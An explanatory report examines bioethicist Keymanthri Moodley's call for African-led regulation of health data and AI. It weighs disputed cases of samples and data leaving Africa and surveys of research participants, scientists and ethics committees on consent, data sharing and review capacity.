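# Keymanthri Moodley's call for African-led regulation of health AI and data science

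## Keymanthri Moodley and the argument for African rules

Keymanthri Moodley is a South African physician and bioethicist who argues that African countries need their own rules for health data and for the artificial intelligence (AI) that researchers build from it. In her account, foreign scientists have long taken biological samples and medical information out of Africa and given little back, and the laws and committees that should prevent this do not do so reliably. AI makes this problem more serious because it depends on big data, or data sets so large, fast-growing and varied that analysing them requires computational methods. Moodley made her career at Stellenbosch University in the Western Cape. Much of her work on AI comes from a project there called Research for Ethical Data Science in Southern Africa (REDSSA), which the US government funded.

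### From family medicine to research ethics

Moodley trained in hospital medicine in Durban, moved to the Western Cape in 1993, and worked as a family physician at the Bishop Lavis Day Hospital while studying applied ethics part time (Stellenbosch University, 2019). She had a doctorate in the subject by 2004. She founded Stellenbosch University's Centre for Medical Ethics and Law, now a division, and led it for years. It is one of twelve World Health Organization (WHO) collaborating centres in bioethics and was the first in Africa, according to DS-I Africa's *Plenary Session*, a page of speaker biographies.

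Moodley has both conducted research and helped regulate it. InterAcademy Partnership's *Keymanthri Moodley* lists more than a decade of running clinical trials, along with service on her university's research ethics committee (REC), which must approve research on people before it starts. In 2010 the Ministry of Health appointed her to the board of the Medical Research Council and to the National Health Research Ethics Council (NHREC), which registers South Africa's RECs and writes national guidance for them. Ten years later she criticised the oversight system she had served in, writing that the country needed a functioning oversight body for research ethics, as Medical Brief's *Research imperialism shows need for functioning SA research ethics oversight body* reported.

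Moodley is now an emeritus professor at Stellenbosch and an adjunct professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, according to *Keymanthri Moodley*, a biography from a November 2025 webinar held by IFPMA, a pharmaceutical industry federation. Some other pages still list her as head of the division. She co-chairs a WHO working group on clinical ethics and belongs to the WHO's Ethics and AI Expert Group, so she argues for local rules without rejecting global ones.

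### REDSSA and its American funder

REDSSA was one small part of Harnessing Data Science for Health Discovery and Innovation in Africa (DS-I Africa), a programme the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched to build a network of health data scientists across the continent. The programme's first stage cost $88 million and comprised 38 awards across 22 African countries and the United States (Neuzil and Tromberg, 2024, *Harnessing Data Science for Health Discovery and Innovation in Africa (DS-I Africa)*). African investigators lead nearly all of the projects (Agamah, Mistry and colleagues, 2025, *How the DS-I Africa Consortium Is Harnessing the Power of Partnerships*), and a steering committee of project representatives and NIH staff governs the programme.

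Four of the 38 projects study ethical, legal and social implications, and each works with at least one scientific "research hub". REDSSA's partner was INFORM-Africa, in which Nigerian and South African institutes use large data streams, some from mobile phones, to track epidemics such as COVID-19 and HIV. These partnerships are meant to let ethicists see problems while the science is under way.

The plan for REDSSA had three phases, which HigherGov's *Research for Ethical Data Science in Southern Africa (REDSSA)*, an entry in a database of US government awards, sets out:

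1. Find out what people with a stake in data science think of it and where current guidance fails them, through interviews and public contests for ideas, with ethics consultants working inside the hubs meanwhile.
2. Write guidance from those findings and from international practice, drawing on southern African ideas of solidarity, sharing and mutual benefit.
3. Set up a regional network of ethicists that would outlast the grant.

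The guidance was for research hubs and similar initiatives. REDSSA had no power to make law, and a hub's guidance binds nobody outside the hub. REDSSA therefore could not deliver the wider regulation Moodley argues for.

The grant, which has ended, came to $896,204, about one per cent of what the first stage cost. NIH brought its end date forward by eighteen months, from 31 July 2026 to 31 January 2025, and HigherGov's entry gives no reason. GroundUp's *World’s largest research funder lifts ban on South Africa* describes how the United States began halting money for South African projects that same month. The halt may explain what happened to REDSSA, but the dates alone cannot settle it. The programme's coordinating centre, at the University of Cape Town, is also South African, and in August 2025 HigherGov's *eLwazi Open Data Science Platform and Coordinating Center* still showed that grant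 as running to June 2026.

The future of DS-I Africa as a whole is also unclear. In September 2024 Neuzil and Tromberg, who direct two NIH institutes, asked for $95.65 million for a five-year second stage, with awards to follow in November 2026. Their plan kept research on ethics but proposed to "de-emphasize less generalizable legal implications research" and leave legal questions about particular projects to the hubs. That choice is awkward for anyone who thinks African countries need their own binding rules, because national law does not generalise. By late February 2026 the official programme page, Fogarty International Center's *Harnessing Data Science for Health Discovery and Innovation in Africa (DS-I Africa)*, listed the programme as closed to applications. DS-I Africa devoted a session of its May 2026 meeting to sustainability and scheduled Moodley, subject to confirmation, to present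 REDSSA.

NIH lifted its ban on South African research in a memo of 17 August 2026. GroundUp found scientists there relieved but wary. Under the memo, the Fogarty International Center, NIH's global health arm, still does not support applications from South Africa for research training. This restriction affects the kind of work Moodley has done, as her division has trained 40 mid-career professionals from ten African countries in bioethics.

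Moodley was calling for African leadership in 2020, a year before the REDSSA grant began, and the grant's American funding does not make the argument false. A South African university led REDSSA, but an agency in the United States decided when it ended, which shows that an institution can lead a project without controlling it.

### From a patient's record to an AI tool

MADIVA, another DS-I Africa hub, illustrates where the rules apply. It studies people who have several chronic diseases at once, using health, population and genetic data from Bushbuckridge in rural South Africa and from Nairobi in Kenya. One of its studies looks at which people without diabetes at the start had developed it five years later. Researchers can use records like these to train a machine-learning program, which adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match known outcomes. They then test the program on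 records it has not yet processed. If it does well, a clinic can use it to estimate a new patient's risk.

People give consent when they donate blood or answer questions, which may be before anyone has thought of the algorithm their data will be used for. Researchers may therefore ask for broad consent, which is permission for unspecified future research, usually with an REC approving each later use. The alternative is tiered consent, where participants agree to or refuse each use separately, such as storage, export or commercial use. The REC has to approve the study before it starts and check that later work fits what participants agreed to.

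When research data are transferred, a contract called a data transfer agreement (DTA) sets out what the recipient may do with them. A material transfer agreement (MTA) does the same for biological samples. A data access committee (DAC) may also decide who can use a stored data set and for what purpose.

These checks cover people, samples and records, but they do not automatically cover the finished program. The program contains patterns learned from the records and can be copied abroad even if the records stay in the country. Unless the consent form or contract mentions such products, the people who supplied the data may have no say over where the program goes or who profits from it.

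Even the familiar steps are hard to get right. In Fogarty International Center's *Sharing health data responsibly* (2026), Michèle Ramsay, who co-leads MADIVA, calls the job "far more complex than anybody anticipated". Her team had to negotiate with the research groups that held the data, make sure ethics committees had approved each study in line with participants' consent, stay within the law, and combine data from different countries. Her colleague Scott Hazelhurst turned to a doctoral student in law, Daphine Tinashe Nyachowe, for help with guidelines. The resulting policy controls who can see the data and when, and allows an embargo so that local researchers can publish first. An African team thus wrote workable rules without waiting for new legislation, but the work took up part of a student's doctoral research.

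Research using mobile phone data may involve no consent. Many people have no idea that researchers use records of their locations and calls.

### What Moodley and Rennie say about Africa's position

Moodley and Stuart Rennie, a bioethicist at the University of North Carolina, give the fullest short explanation of why this should worry Africans in particular in their 2023 editorial, *The many faces of the big data revolution in health*. The editorial introduced a special issue of the *South African Journal of Science* with papers from REDSSA and INFORM-Africa. Doctors and researchers in Africa have complained for decades of a "data vacuum", and Moodley and Rennie expect real gains from filling it. Pooling scattered records on Long COVID could reveal patterns that don't show up in any single clinic's records. Phone data on people's movements could improve public health policy well beyond the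 pandemic.

They then give three reasons why Africa is especially vulnerable. First, scholars who study the politics and ethics of data have concentrated on rich countries, and African work in the field is young. Second, the African public seems to know very little about data science or the concerns it raises. Third, when people call data the "new gold" or the "new oil", Africans who live with the results of colonial plunder have reason to ask who will own it.

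Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Moodley and Rennie say that public awareness needs empirical research, and they are guessing when they write that people in rich countries "may have" a stronger sense of how others use their data. The historical point explains distrust better than it proves that any particular project is unfair. The editors conclude from it only that large initiatives with outside funding, including DS-I Africa, may have to work to earn trust however good their intentions.

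Moodley is blunter when she writes alone. Her 2020 commentary in the *South African Medical Journal*, *Research imperialism resurfaces in South Africa*, criticised a digital health survey by researchers in Britain. In it she uses "safari research" and "parachute research", existing terms for studies in which foreign scientists arrive, collect what they need and leave. Related terms include "exploitation" and, for samples, "biopiracy". She wrote that electronic data collection had "opened the floodgates for global misuse of research data from the Global South". Research Professional News quoted that line in *Gaps in ethics rules could leave South Africa’s population open to exploitation*.

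The social theorists Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2018 for the way companies and states turn human life into data that they can extract and sell, much as colonial powers took land and resources. Other writers now apply it to African health data. Moodley and Rennie's editorial links worries about data to colonial plunder but does not use the term. An ethics committee can refuse to approve safari research, which is done by identifiable scientists, but it could not stop data colonialism in Couldry and Mejias's sense, which describes a whole economy in rich countries as well as poor ones.

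### Three claims to test

Moodley's argument combines three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. Samples and data leave Africa on unequal terms.
2. The safeguards that ought to prevent this are uneven, or nobody designed them with AI in mind.
3. Countries can share general ethical principles, but they have to make the binding rules themselves.

The evidence of unequal terms comes from individual cases, which show what participants agreed to, who sent the material where, and who gained. The best known are the disputes over African DNA samples at Britain's Sanger Institute and over the world's response to the omicron variant. Such cases can prove that abuse happens, but they are poor evidence of how often, because fair contracts don't prompt angry commentaries. Fair arrangements also exist. Adebamowo, Callier and colleagues (2023), in *The promise of data science for health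 research in Africa*, describe H3Africa, a $176 million genomics programme whose rules made African institutions the main recipients of grants and gave African researchers protected time to publish before their data became public. A funder's conditions secured those terms without any new national law.

The best evidence for the claim about safeguards comes from the people who run them and the people they are supposed to protect, which is why REDSSA surveyed scientists and ethics committee members. Moodley's public position is severe. According to the summary of one of her articles in the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, legislation and academic governance bodies are failing to safeguard African participants in genomics research. Adebamowo and colleagues, writing from Nigeria, take a milder view. They think an institution's own committee can handle a data project confined to that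 institution, though it may lack the expertise even for that, and that data science often conflicts with the established way of reviewing research. Their support is useful but not wholly independent, since several of them also work within DS-I Africa.

The claim about local rules is the most open to dispute. Moodley and Rennie see "no need to reinvent the wheel" on general principles for AI, because the WHO's are meant to apply anywhere. They write that governments, companies, civil society and international bodies are responsible for putting those principles into policy and law. This leaves open how much one country's rules should differ from another's. "African rules" might mean a single framework for the continent or more than fifty national ones. Separate national frameworks could hurt the scientists they are supposed to help. MADIVA's data come from South Africa and Kenya, and its researchers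 must negotiate every difference between the two countries' laws before they can combine the data.

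## Disputed cases of African samples and data going abroad

Moodley and her colleagues cite four episodes to argue that samples and data leave Africa on unequal terms: the export of Ebola samples from West Africa, a dispute over DNA at a British genetics laboratory, a British survey of South African health workers, and the world's reaction to the omicron variant of the coronavirus. The evidence is good for some and thin for others. Moodley's own university was a party to the DNA dispute.

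### Ebola samples from West Africa

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people, and medical workers took hundreds of thousands of blood samples from patients and suspected patients. Most of the samples probably no longer exist, but thousands went to laboratories abroad, as McKenna wrote in *Colonialists Are Coming For Blood* (2019).

It is unclear how many thousand samples went abroad. Moodley, Cengiz and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics and governance challenges related to genomic data sharing in southern Africa*, put the number at about 50,000 and write that the samples left without consent or export permits. Singh, Cadigan and Moodley (2021), in *Challenges to biobanking in LMICs during COVID-19*, say more than 50,000. The figure may be right, but it is poorly supported. The 2022 article gives no reference for it, and the 2021 article cites Moodley's own *Africa's genetic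 material is still being misused* (2020), in which she writes only of "thousands".

Public Health England (PHE), then a British government agency, ran three diagnostic laboratories in Sierra Leone during the Ebola outbreak and moved most of their leftover specimens to Britain in 2015. The resulting biobank, or store of samples for research, holds about 9,955 samples, of which 1,108 tested positive for Ebola, according to Hannigan, Whitworth and colleagues (2019), in *The Ministry of Health and Sanitation, Sierra Leone*. Sierra Leone's government approved the transfer and still owns the samples and data. PHE's *Secure specimen transfer from Ebola Biobank to the UK* (2019) also cites an export permit from the country's Pharmacy Board. The group that controls access includes three members from Sierra Leone. Anyone who wants samples needs approval from Sierra Leone's national ethics committee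 and must sign a material transfer agreement that protects the government's rights to any intellectual property.

If the total really was 50,000, this biobank accounts for up to a fifth of it, and the claim that the samples left without permits cannot be true of them all. The complaint about consent holds up better. Patients gave blood for diagnosis and nobody asked them about research, which Hannigan and colleagues acknowledge, explaining that the priority was to deliver care and limit the outbreak. (Several of them work for PHE or the Sierra Leonean ministry, so they are describing their own arrangement.)

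Other exports look worse. African Arguments' *Insiders Insight* summarises an investigation by the journalist Emmanuel Freudenthal, who found that researchers from the United States, Britain, Germany and elsewhere took samples while the governments of Sierra Leone, Liberia and Guinea knew little about it. Some of those governments later wrote to the laboratories to assert ownership, but some received no response. *Regulating clinical trials in a resource-limited setting*, by Sierra Leone's drug regulators, reports that "several local and international institutions" took part in unauthorised exports. The regulators' board then set up a permit system with the health ministry and the national security office. Applicants must now supply evidence of informed consent and an MTA, and the regulators expect a yearly report on findings from the exported samples.

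The laboratories that received samples gained material for work on vaccines, treatments and tests. African Arguments says someone will probably make money from the samples too, but names no product. The documented harm is loss of control over the samples. Singh and colleagues report that the WHO tried to make an inventory of those that remained but failed because some countries, mostly rich ones, would not cooperate. They add that West African scientists were ultimately unable to use the samples. That is too sweeping, because one of the first four projects to use PHE's biobank, a study of feverish children who did not have Ebola, has a co-leader at the military hospital in Freetown. The other three have leaders at British institutions.

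Many of the patients Freudenthal met said they would have agreed if anyone had asked. For samples without clear consent records, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Research in global health emergencies* recommends basing any new use on discussions with governments, research leaders, and community representatives or survivors' groups.

### The Sanger Institute and the gene chip

In October 2019 *The Times* of London reported whistleblowers' allegations that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics laboratory near Cambridge, had used hundreds of African DNA samples, some from the Nama people of southern Africa, to develop commercial applications without the donors' consent. The product was a gene chip, or microarray, which tests a person's DNA for many known variants at once. *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*, published by Research Professional News, describes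 the allegations and Stellenbosch's response. Stellenbosch, which employs Moodley, had supplied some of the samples and was the complainant in the dispute she writes about.

Everyone on the Stellenbosch side agrees that the donors consented to research and not to commerce. They disagree about how the DNA reached Cambridge. Malherbe and Harriman, in *When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*, a conference poster from Stellenbosch and the University of Sussex, describe four steps:

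1. Stellenbosch sent the material to a university in the United States, with export permits and ethics clearance. The MTA barred the recipient from passing it to anyone else without Stellenbosch's written consent.
2. The material moved to a second American university without that consent and without a new MTA, apparently when a researcher changed jobs.
3. The second university sent it on to Sanger, again without Stellenbosch's approval.
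4. Sanger used the material or data for commercial purposes.

*Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa* (Singh and Moodley, 2021) gives a different version, in which the transfer to Sanger was part of the agreed MTA and the trouble began when Sanger allegedly passed samples to a third party to make the chips. These accounts can't both be right. The difference matters because, in the poster's version, American universities had already broken the contract before Sanger received anything.

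The Sanger Institute denies wrongdoing. It says that one employee proposed a commercial use, which it did not pursue, and that it has sold no product based on the research and will receive no revenue from it. A barrister who examined the whistleblowers' complaints in 2018 found no wrongdoing. Sanger later obtained an opinion from intellectual property lawyers, who concluded that it had not breached its contracts or infringed anyone's intellectual property. That conclusion does not settle whether the proposed commercial use was consistent with what donors had agreed to.

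The evidence supports only the claim that a plan for commercial use got far enough to alarm insiders, and nobody has produced evidence of a sale. Malherbe and Harriman nevertheless present commercial use as a fact. Stellenbosch said it had a written undertaking from Sanger that the commercial activities "have been stopped", which seems to conflict with Sanger's statement that it never pursued the proposal.

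In March 2019, Stellenbosch had demanded the return of the samples and data. Reports conflict on what happened next. TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019) reported on 16 October that the university had received neither. In a statement emailed the same day, Therina Theron, a senior Stellenbosch official, said that all remaining samples were back "to the best of our knowledge" and that the data were on their way.

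According to the poster, Sanger approached Stellenbosch about benefit sharing only after the whistleblowers had spoken up. Benefit sharing means returning some of the gains to the people or institutions that supplied the samples. Stellenbosch refused because donors had never agreed to commercial use, and a share of the proceeds could not change that. Malherbe and Harriman also criticise their own side, saying that Stellenbosch was the custodian of the samples, handed that role to a collaborator and "lost control".

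### Would South African data law prevent a repeat?

In *Allegations of misuse of African DNA in the UK* (2021), Moodley and Kleinsmidt ask whether the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), South Africa's general data protection law, would stop the same thing from happening again. The article appeared online in August 2020, just as the Act was taking effect. POPIA does not cover samples stripped of identifying details if nobody can work out whose they are. But a genome is a kind of identifier, and Moodley and Kleinsmidt doubt that anyone can ever truly de-identify a genetic sample. If they are right, removing names would not be enough to exempt an institution from the Act.

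Besides the Act, Moodley and Kleinsmidt point to the fact that neither the donors nor the South African researchers had agreed to commercialisation. They recommend that any consent process offering broad consent include an explicit discussion of commercial use and benefit sharing.

Singh and Moodley explain that section 13 of the Act requires a specific, explicitly defined purpose for collecting personal information, and that section 15 requires later uses to be compatible with that purpose. Under these sections, a donor who agreed to a study of population history could reasonably object to a commercial gene chip. However, South Africa's 2015 research ethics guidelines accept broad consent, and Singh and Moodley warn that the Act and the guidelines could seem contradictory.

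Later legal writing points to a bigger gap, which is that POPIA applies only to information entered in a record. According to *An open access genomics database of South Africans* (2023), the DNA in a test tube is not a record, so the Act begins to apply when a laboratory sequences the DNA and stores the result. *Who would own the HeLa cell line* reaches the same conclusion. On this reading, POPIA could restrict what a South African institution does with sequence data, but would not have stopped an American university from posting tubes of DNA to a colleague.

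The physical samples need a contract. *South Africa's new standard material transfer agreement* argues that the country's standard MTA can complement the Act. But the Stellenbosch samples already had an MTA. According to the poster, it prohibited what then happened, and the parties had agreed that South African law would apply. The American partner either did not know the terms or did not enforce them. It did not help that American law, unlike South African law, does not treat extracted DNA as human tissue.

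### The University of Kent's abortion survey

In September 2020 *Medical Brief*, an electronic newsletter that reaches about 46,000 South African health professionals, carried an invitation from the University of Kent in Britain to answer a survey on access to abortion. Moodley suspected that the study had no South African researchers and no approval from a South African research ethics committee, and the researcher leading it confirmed both points in writing. In her 2020 commentary on "research imperialism", Moodley reports only this reply from Kent and quotes no defence of the study.

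Moodley cites a national guideline under which a researcher living in South Africa must lead every biomedical project and a registered South African research ethics committee must approve it. The requirement for a local leader may not cover a questionnaire for doctors, since the guideline's title refers to clinical trials. The National Health Research Ethics Council might have settled the question, but it had not existed since November 2019, when the government failed to appoint a new council.

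Her larger point is that technology lets researchers collect data without the travel that safari research used to require. Visiting researchers need hosts and often a permit, and an official can ask for papers when blood samples cross a border. A survey link needs none of this, and the Kent researchers encouraged recipients to share theirs on social media. Much of the data that AI developers want can also leave a country unnoticed.

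In this case, Moodley worried that a study designed without local knowledge could increase the stigma that women seeking abortions face, put health workers at risk, and produce findings that others might use to restrict legal abortion. She does not report that any of this happened. The respondents were professionals giving their views, and they could ignore the invitation. This is the weakest of the four cases as evidence of exploitation, but it is a good illustration of how easily a foreign study can bypass local review.

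### Omicron and the GISAID database

On 25 November 2021, South Africa's health minister and a team of scientists announced a new variant of the coronavirus. The country's genomic surveillance network, working with scientists in Botswana, uploaded the variant's genetic sequence to GISAID, an international database of virus genomes. The WHO named the variant omicron, and many countries immediately banned travel from southern Africa.

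The scientists shared the omicron sequence voluntarily, and vaccine companies began updating their products as soon as they had it. The countries that had raised the alarm suffered as a result. Tourism declined, medical supplies arrived late and some scientists received death threats. Because of the travel bans, researchers at the University of Cape Town could not get laboratory reagents for studying omicron from their partners in California. Moodley and colleagues call the bans unscientific because the variant was already present in other countries. Their criticism is partly first-hand, since one of her co-authors, Tulio de Oliveira, led the team credited with identifying omicron.

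They connect the bans to unequal access to vaccines, though sharing the sequence did not cause that inequality. By October 2022, 75% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 33% of South Africans and 23% of Africans. Updated vaccines were already available in parts of Europe and North America, and the authors expected southern Africa to be among the last to get them.

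GISAID came out of an earlier dispute about fairness. In 2007 Indonesia refused to give the WHO samples of H5N1 bird flu after officials learned that an Australian company planned to use Indonesian samples for a vaccine, with no arrangement to make it available to poorer countries. GISAID launched in 2008 with terms meant to reassure contributors. Users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the specimens and sequences, and try to collaborate with them. They may share the data only with people who have accepted the same terms.

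Other databases, such as GenBank in the United States, impose no such conditions, and prominent scientists in North America and Europe have asked for coronavirus genomes to be shared just as openly. They argue that researchers have more trouble combining and comparing sequences they cannot freely repost, and that in a pandemic the delay may slow the response to a new variant. African scientists have defended the restrictions because rich countries usually have more people and equipment to analyse public data, so a laboratory that shares a sequence may find within days that someone else has written the paper.

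Both sides have a point, and GISAID's compromise is modest. The terms Moodley and colleagues describe protect credit for contributors but do not entitle them to vaccines or a share of vaccine revenue.

The co-authors want African researchers on GISAID's board, because its governing bodies had no African members and Indonesia and China were the only low- and middle-income countries represented. They suggest "data authorship", which would name the people who collected the data when others publish from them, and permanent identifiers that link those people to every later use. They also want every country to be able to sequence genomes, which might do more than the other proposals to prevent a repeat of what happened with omicron. A country with good laboratories is likely to find a variant first and be blamed for it, but this is less likely if its neighbours are also sequencing.

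### Would African rules have helped?

Four disputes cannot show how common abuse is. Estimating that would require a count of all the samples and data sets that leave African countries, including those that leave on fair terms. The WHO could not get such a count even for Ebola. The Nuffield Council has proposed a public register of samples collected during emergencies, which would provide part of this count.

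The cases are more useful for judging what a local rule can do. The Ebola case best supports Moodley's position, because Sierra Leone responded to unauthorised exports with its own permit system. In the Kent case, South Africa already had rules but no functioning national council to enforce them, and a new law would not have filled the council's vacancies. The Sanger case is harder to solve with a local rule. If the poster's account is correct, a contract under South African law prohibited the transfer but did not prevent it, because the people bound by the contract were in another country. Stricter South African rules would have made little difference unless Stellenbosch could also track the samples and act quickly against a partner abroad.

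Omicron fits the argument poorly, because the damage came from foreign governments' decisions about their borders, which no South African data law could have prevented. Tighter control over data might have made things worse if scientists had needed to wait for permission before warning anyone. In response to the bans, Moodley and colleagues argue that a travel ban should be proportionate and should give way to any less restrictive measure that would work. But that is a principle for international health law, and GISAID cannot enforce it.

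## Surveys of research participants, scientists and ethics committees

Moodley and her colleagues at Stellenbosch interviewed 200 participants in South African medical research in 2011 and 2012. A decade later, they surveyed 160 scientists and 140 ethics committee members across sub-Saharan Africa, and interviewed 16 health researchers at length.

For the three later studies, the team recruited largely through the professional networks of Moodley's centre, and some of those contacts brought in colleagues. People connected to a bioethics centre probably think about data governance more than the average scientist does, so the percentages are only a rough guide to views across the respondents' professions.

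### What participants wanted done with their blood

*It's my blood* (Moodley, Sibanda and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 200 research participants at six sites in the Western Cape and Pretoria. All were already enrolled in studies that collected samples. Most (77.5%) were comfortable with researchers storing leftover samples. Almost half (49.5%) wanted researchers to contact them every time they reused a sample, even after interviewers had explained that an ethics committee could decide for them. The other half were content to leave the decision to the committee.

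In her 2020 article on the misuse of African genetic material, Moodley wrote that "many" participants were concerned about the export of their samples and data. But three-quarters of the 200 participants did not object to export, and 25 objected strongly. The export results also covered only samples, not data. One objector wanted the blood to stay in Africa, while others named Zimbabwe, Somalia or "the African countries" as places it must not go, so a rule that kept samples on the continent would satisfy only some objectors.

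More participants, 79 (39.5%), would mind if researchers made money from the research, and 34 of those wanted a share. Moodley and colleagues attribute this to a disagreement about ownership, because researchers regard a sample as a donation while many participants still think of it as theirs. Moodley's team quotes a consent form stating that the university does not intend to share royalties, and suspects that people sign such forms without taking this in.

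Forty-one participants, a fifth of those who had formally consented, said they had no choice about giving a sample. "They just said they have to take my blood," one recalled. This result is less prominent but may matter more, because adding options to the consent form won't solve the problem of people believing they could not refuse.

The survey was also limited to sites where the lead researcher accepted its questions. Interviews were in English and Afrikaans, although 17% of participants spoke Xhosa at home. Results from elsewhere in Africa differ. In an earlier Ugandan survey of 343 people, 95% would allow reuse without fresh consent if an ethics committee approved. In a Nigerian study, half of the interviewees favoured broad consent, and the rest were split equally between restricted and tiered consent. These differences are a reason for caution about any single consent rule for the continent.

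### Tiered consent and the practical case for broad consent

Moodley proposes tiered consent. Suppose a woman gives blood to a diabetes study in Cape Town. On the consent form she allows storage, asks the biobank to contact her before sending anything abroad, and refuses commercial use. Two years later, a local team can use the stored blood to study kidney disease once an ethics committee approves. If a laboratory in Boston then asks for a sample, the biobank has to reach her first, and the blood stays in Cape Town if her phone number has changed. The biobank can't give her test results to a company that wants to train a diagnostic program on them.

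The case would be harder if a university trained such a program for research and licensed it to a company three years later. Whether the participant's refusal of commercial use covered that would depend on the wording of the consent form. Moodley says the language about commercialisation is often vague, and she wants community representatives on ethics committees to check that participants can understand it.

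The authors' conclusion that participants find tiered consent more acceptable is an inference, because the reported results compare repeated contact with committee approval and do not show how people would respond to an actual tiered form. Tiered consent could suit both halves of the 2011–2012 sample, since anyone who trusts the committee can agree to everything.

The case for broad consent is mostly practical. A biobank may keep samples for decades, and nobody can list all the studies scientists will want to do with them. Donors can be hard to contact again because they move, change phone numbers or die. Under tiered consent, a record of each person's choices also has to accompany every sample and every copy of the data. A project that needs export and commercial use would have to leave out everyone who refused either, and those people may differ medically from the ones who agreed. If so,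 an AI tool trained on the remaining data could work less well for the people who refused.

Nature's *Give African research participants more say in genomic data, say scientists* reports that African countries that abandoned broad consent could be at odds with their international partners, because many countries use it in genomics. Jennifer Troyer, who directed the H3Africa genomics programme for NIH, said the programme recommended broad consent so that global work would include African data.

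Supporters of broad consent and supporters of tiered consent disagree less than they seem to. *Regulation of genomic and biobanking research in Africa*, an analysis of guidelines from 22 countries, rejects the older model of consent to a single project as unworkable for this kind of research, and treats both broad and tiered consent as replacements. Moodley objects to broad consent partly because privacy laws may require a specific purpose, and partly because participants often don't understand scientific language about future uses. The second objection also applies to tiered consent, because a tiered form gives people more to understand.

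Good oversight after donation could make broad consent easier to defend. H3Africa's *Responsible governance of genomics data and biospecimens* (2025) describes a DAC that makes its own decisions about samples and data once the original researchers no longer control them. Munung, Ewuoso and colleagues, in *Cultivating an equity-oriented data sharing culture for African health research initiatives*, combine this kind of controlled access with "dynamic consent", which lets participants change their choices over time. Dynamic consent would help donors who change their minds, but only if the biobank can stay in touch with them.

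### How willing scientists are to share

Kabanda, Cengiz and colleagues (2023) surveyed scientists online between June and September 2022 for *Data sharing and data governance in sub-Saharan Africa*. The 160 respondents came from 43 countries, but six countries supplied a disproportionate number of them.

If other researchers' data sets were easy to get, 91.9% of these scientists would use them, and the same proportion would share their own in return. Their sharing practices are looser than Moodley would want. For 38.8%, most sharing happened informally, by email or through services such as Dropbox, which don't require a signed DTA. Asked in an open question how they protected data when sharing, most reported no particular steps.

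Moodley's argument implies that better rules would make scientists readier to share. The answers about depositing data test this, though imperfectly:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I would put at least some of my data in a public repository with no restrictions | 83.8% |
| I would put all of my data in a public repository with no restrictions | 55% |
| I would make my data available if I could set privacy and ethical conditions | 88.2% |

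Kabanda and colleagues treat the rise from 83.8% to 88.2%, a difference of seven people, as evidence that good governance promotes sharing. Since five in six scientists would deposit some data with no restrictions, a lack of rules can hardly be the main thing stopping scientists from sharing. The 55% is a better starting point because it suggests that many scientists hold some data they would release only on conditions. That comparison is still rough, since the statement about conditions doesn't specify how much data they would release. The survey modestly supports placing conditions on sensitive data, but gives very little support to the idea that scientists won't share without them.

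The most common reason for not making data available, given by 41.9% of respondents, was the lack of a framework that makes sharing mandatory. Lack of money came next, at 31.9%. The first finding is not strong support for Moodley's position, because a law requiring sharing would send more data out and would protect participants only if it also included the safeguards Moodley wants.

Nearly all the scientists (94.4%) thought it important that others cite their data, but only 41.3% were happy to exchange data for commercial use with profits. All these answers are self-reported. It is easy to agree to share data on a questionnaire, and the researchers did not check what anyone had actually deposited.

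### How ready ethics committees are

Cengiz, Kabanda and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring perspectives of research ethics committee members*, invited 300 committee members to take an online survey between April and July 2022, and 140 members from 34 countries responded. They report that 64% lacked experience with "data-intense" protocols, meaning research plans that involve large data sets or data sharing. That figure seems to be based on how rarely members saw such protocols, not on any test of skill. They also report that 66% had some difficulty reviewing data-sharing protocols and that 64% said their institution had no DAC.

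Of those surveyed, 40% called their country's rules for sending research data across borders adequate, 25% called them inadequate, 11% said there were none, and the rest were unsure. Opinion was close to evenly divided, since 36% reported either inadequate rules or none. This fits the claim that safeguards are uneven, but not the stronger claim that they are failing everywhere. One member complained that existing legal frameworks were "very restrictive" because the regulators were rigid.

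The researchers also checked whether members knew if their country had a privacy law. They excluded the 33 who were unsure and compared the other 107 answers with the laws in force. Eighty-one members (76%) were right, 16 thought their country had a law when it did not, and 10 were unaware of an existing law. Because 77 of the 107 came from countries with a law, someone who knew nothing and always answered "yes" would have scored 72%, almost as high. However, the question was about laws on *research* data, and a careful lawyer might answer "no" in a country with only a general privacy act.

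Cengiz and colleagues cite findings of a similar lack of expertise in Switzerland, Britain and Australia. The problem is therefore a weaker reason for specifically African rules, though it remains a good reason to train reviewers.

Both surveys closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For the more recent *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, Haule, Mloka and Aboud (2026) interviewed 15 members and 10 heads of secretariat from ten Tanzanian committees between October 2023 and June 2024. The committees had general procedures but nothing specific to AI. Staff could check that an application was complete, but one head of secretariat said that judging an algorithm's fairness or bias was beyond the committee's capacity. Another said that following an AI study after approval was "nearly impossible". Follow-up matters because developers may retrain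 a program on new data, and the version in use may no longer be the one the committee approved.

A shortage of money left some protocols unreviewed for two or three months. Only one of the 15 committee members interviewed was an information technologist, and committees that brought in outside experts had to wait for them.

Mozambique has similar problems. Esperança Sevene, president of its national bioethics committee for health, told a Munich symposium in March 2025 that her unpaid colleagues still met in person and worked from paper copies while the number of complex AI protocols grew. She also described gaps in the committee's understanding of the ethical issues AI raises. Chipinduro, Ramgi and colleagues (2026) summarise her talk in *Proceedings from the CIHLMU 2025 symposium*. Both sources rely on insiders' accounts and neither measures how often committees miss a flaw, but they are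 consistent with the 2022 survey and far more specific about what committees cannot do.

### Binding national law or one guideline for the continent

In *Trust as moral currency*, Brown, Chabilall and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 health researchers from 16 countries between July 2022 and April 2023. The interviews were in English and averaged 45 minutes. They give the reasons behind opinions, which percentages can't, but they are not a fully independent check on the earlier survey of scientists because some interviewees had also taken part in it.

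Many interviewees wanted national law to come first because, unlike an institution's guideline, it is binding. One doubted that a guideline for all of Africa could suit South Africa, Uganda and Egypt at once. It would have to be generic, and each country would still need something more specific. Others wanted rules at every level, and one suggested a code of conduct under the African Union. A researcher who might send data from Mauritius to South Africa didn't know what rules applied there, a problem that national law alone would not solve.

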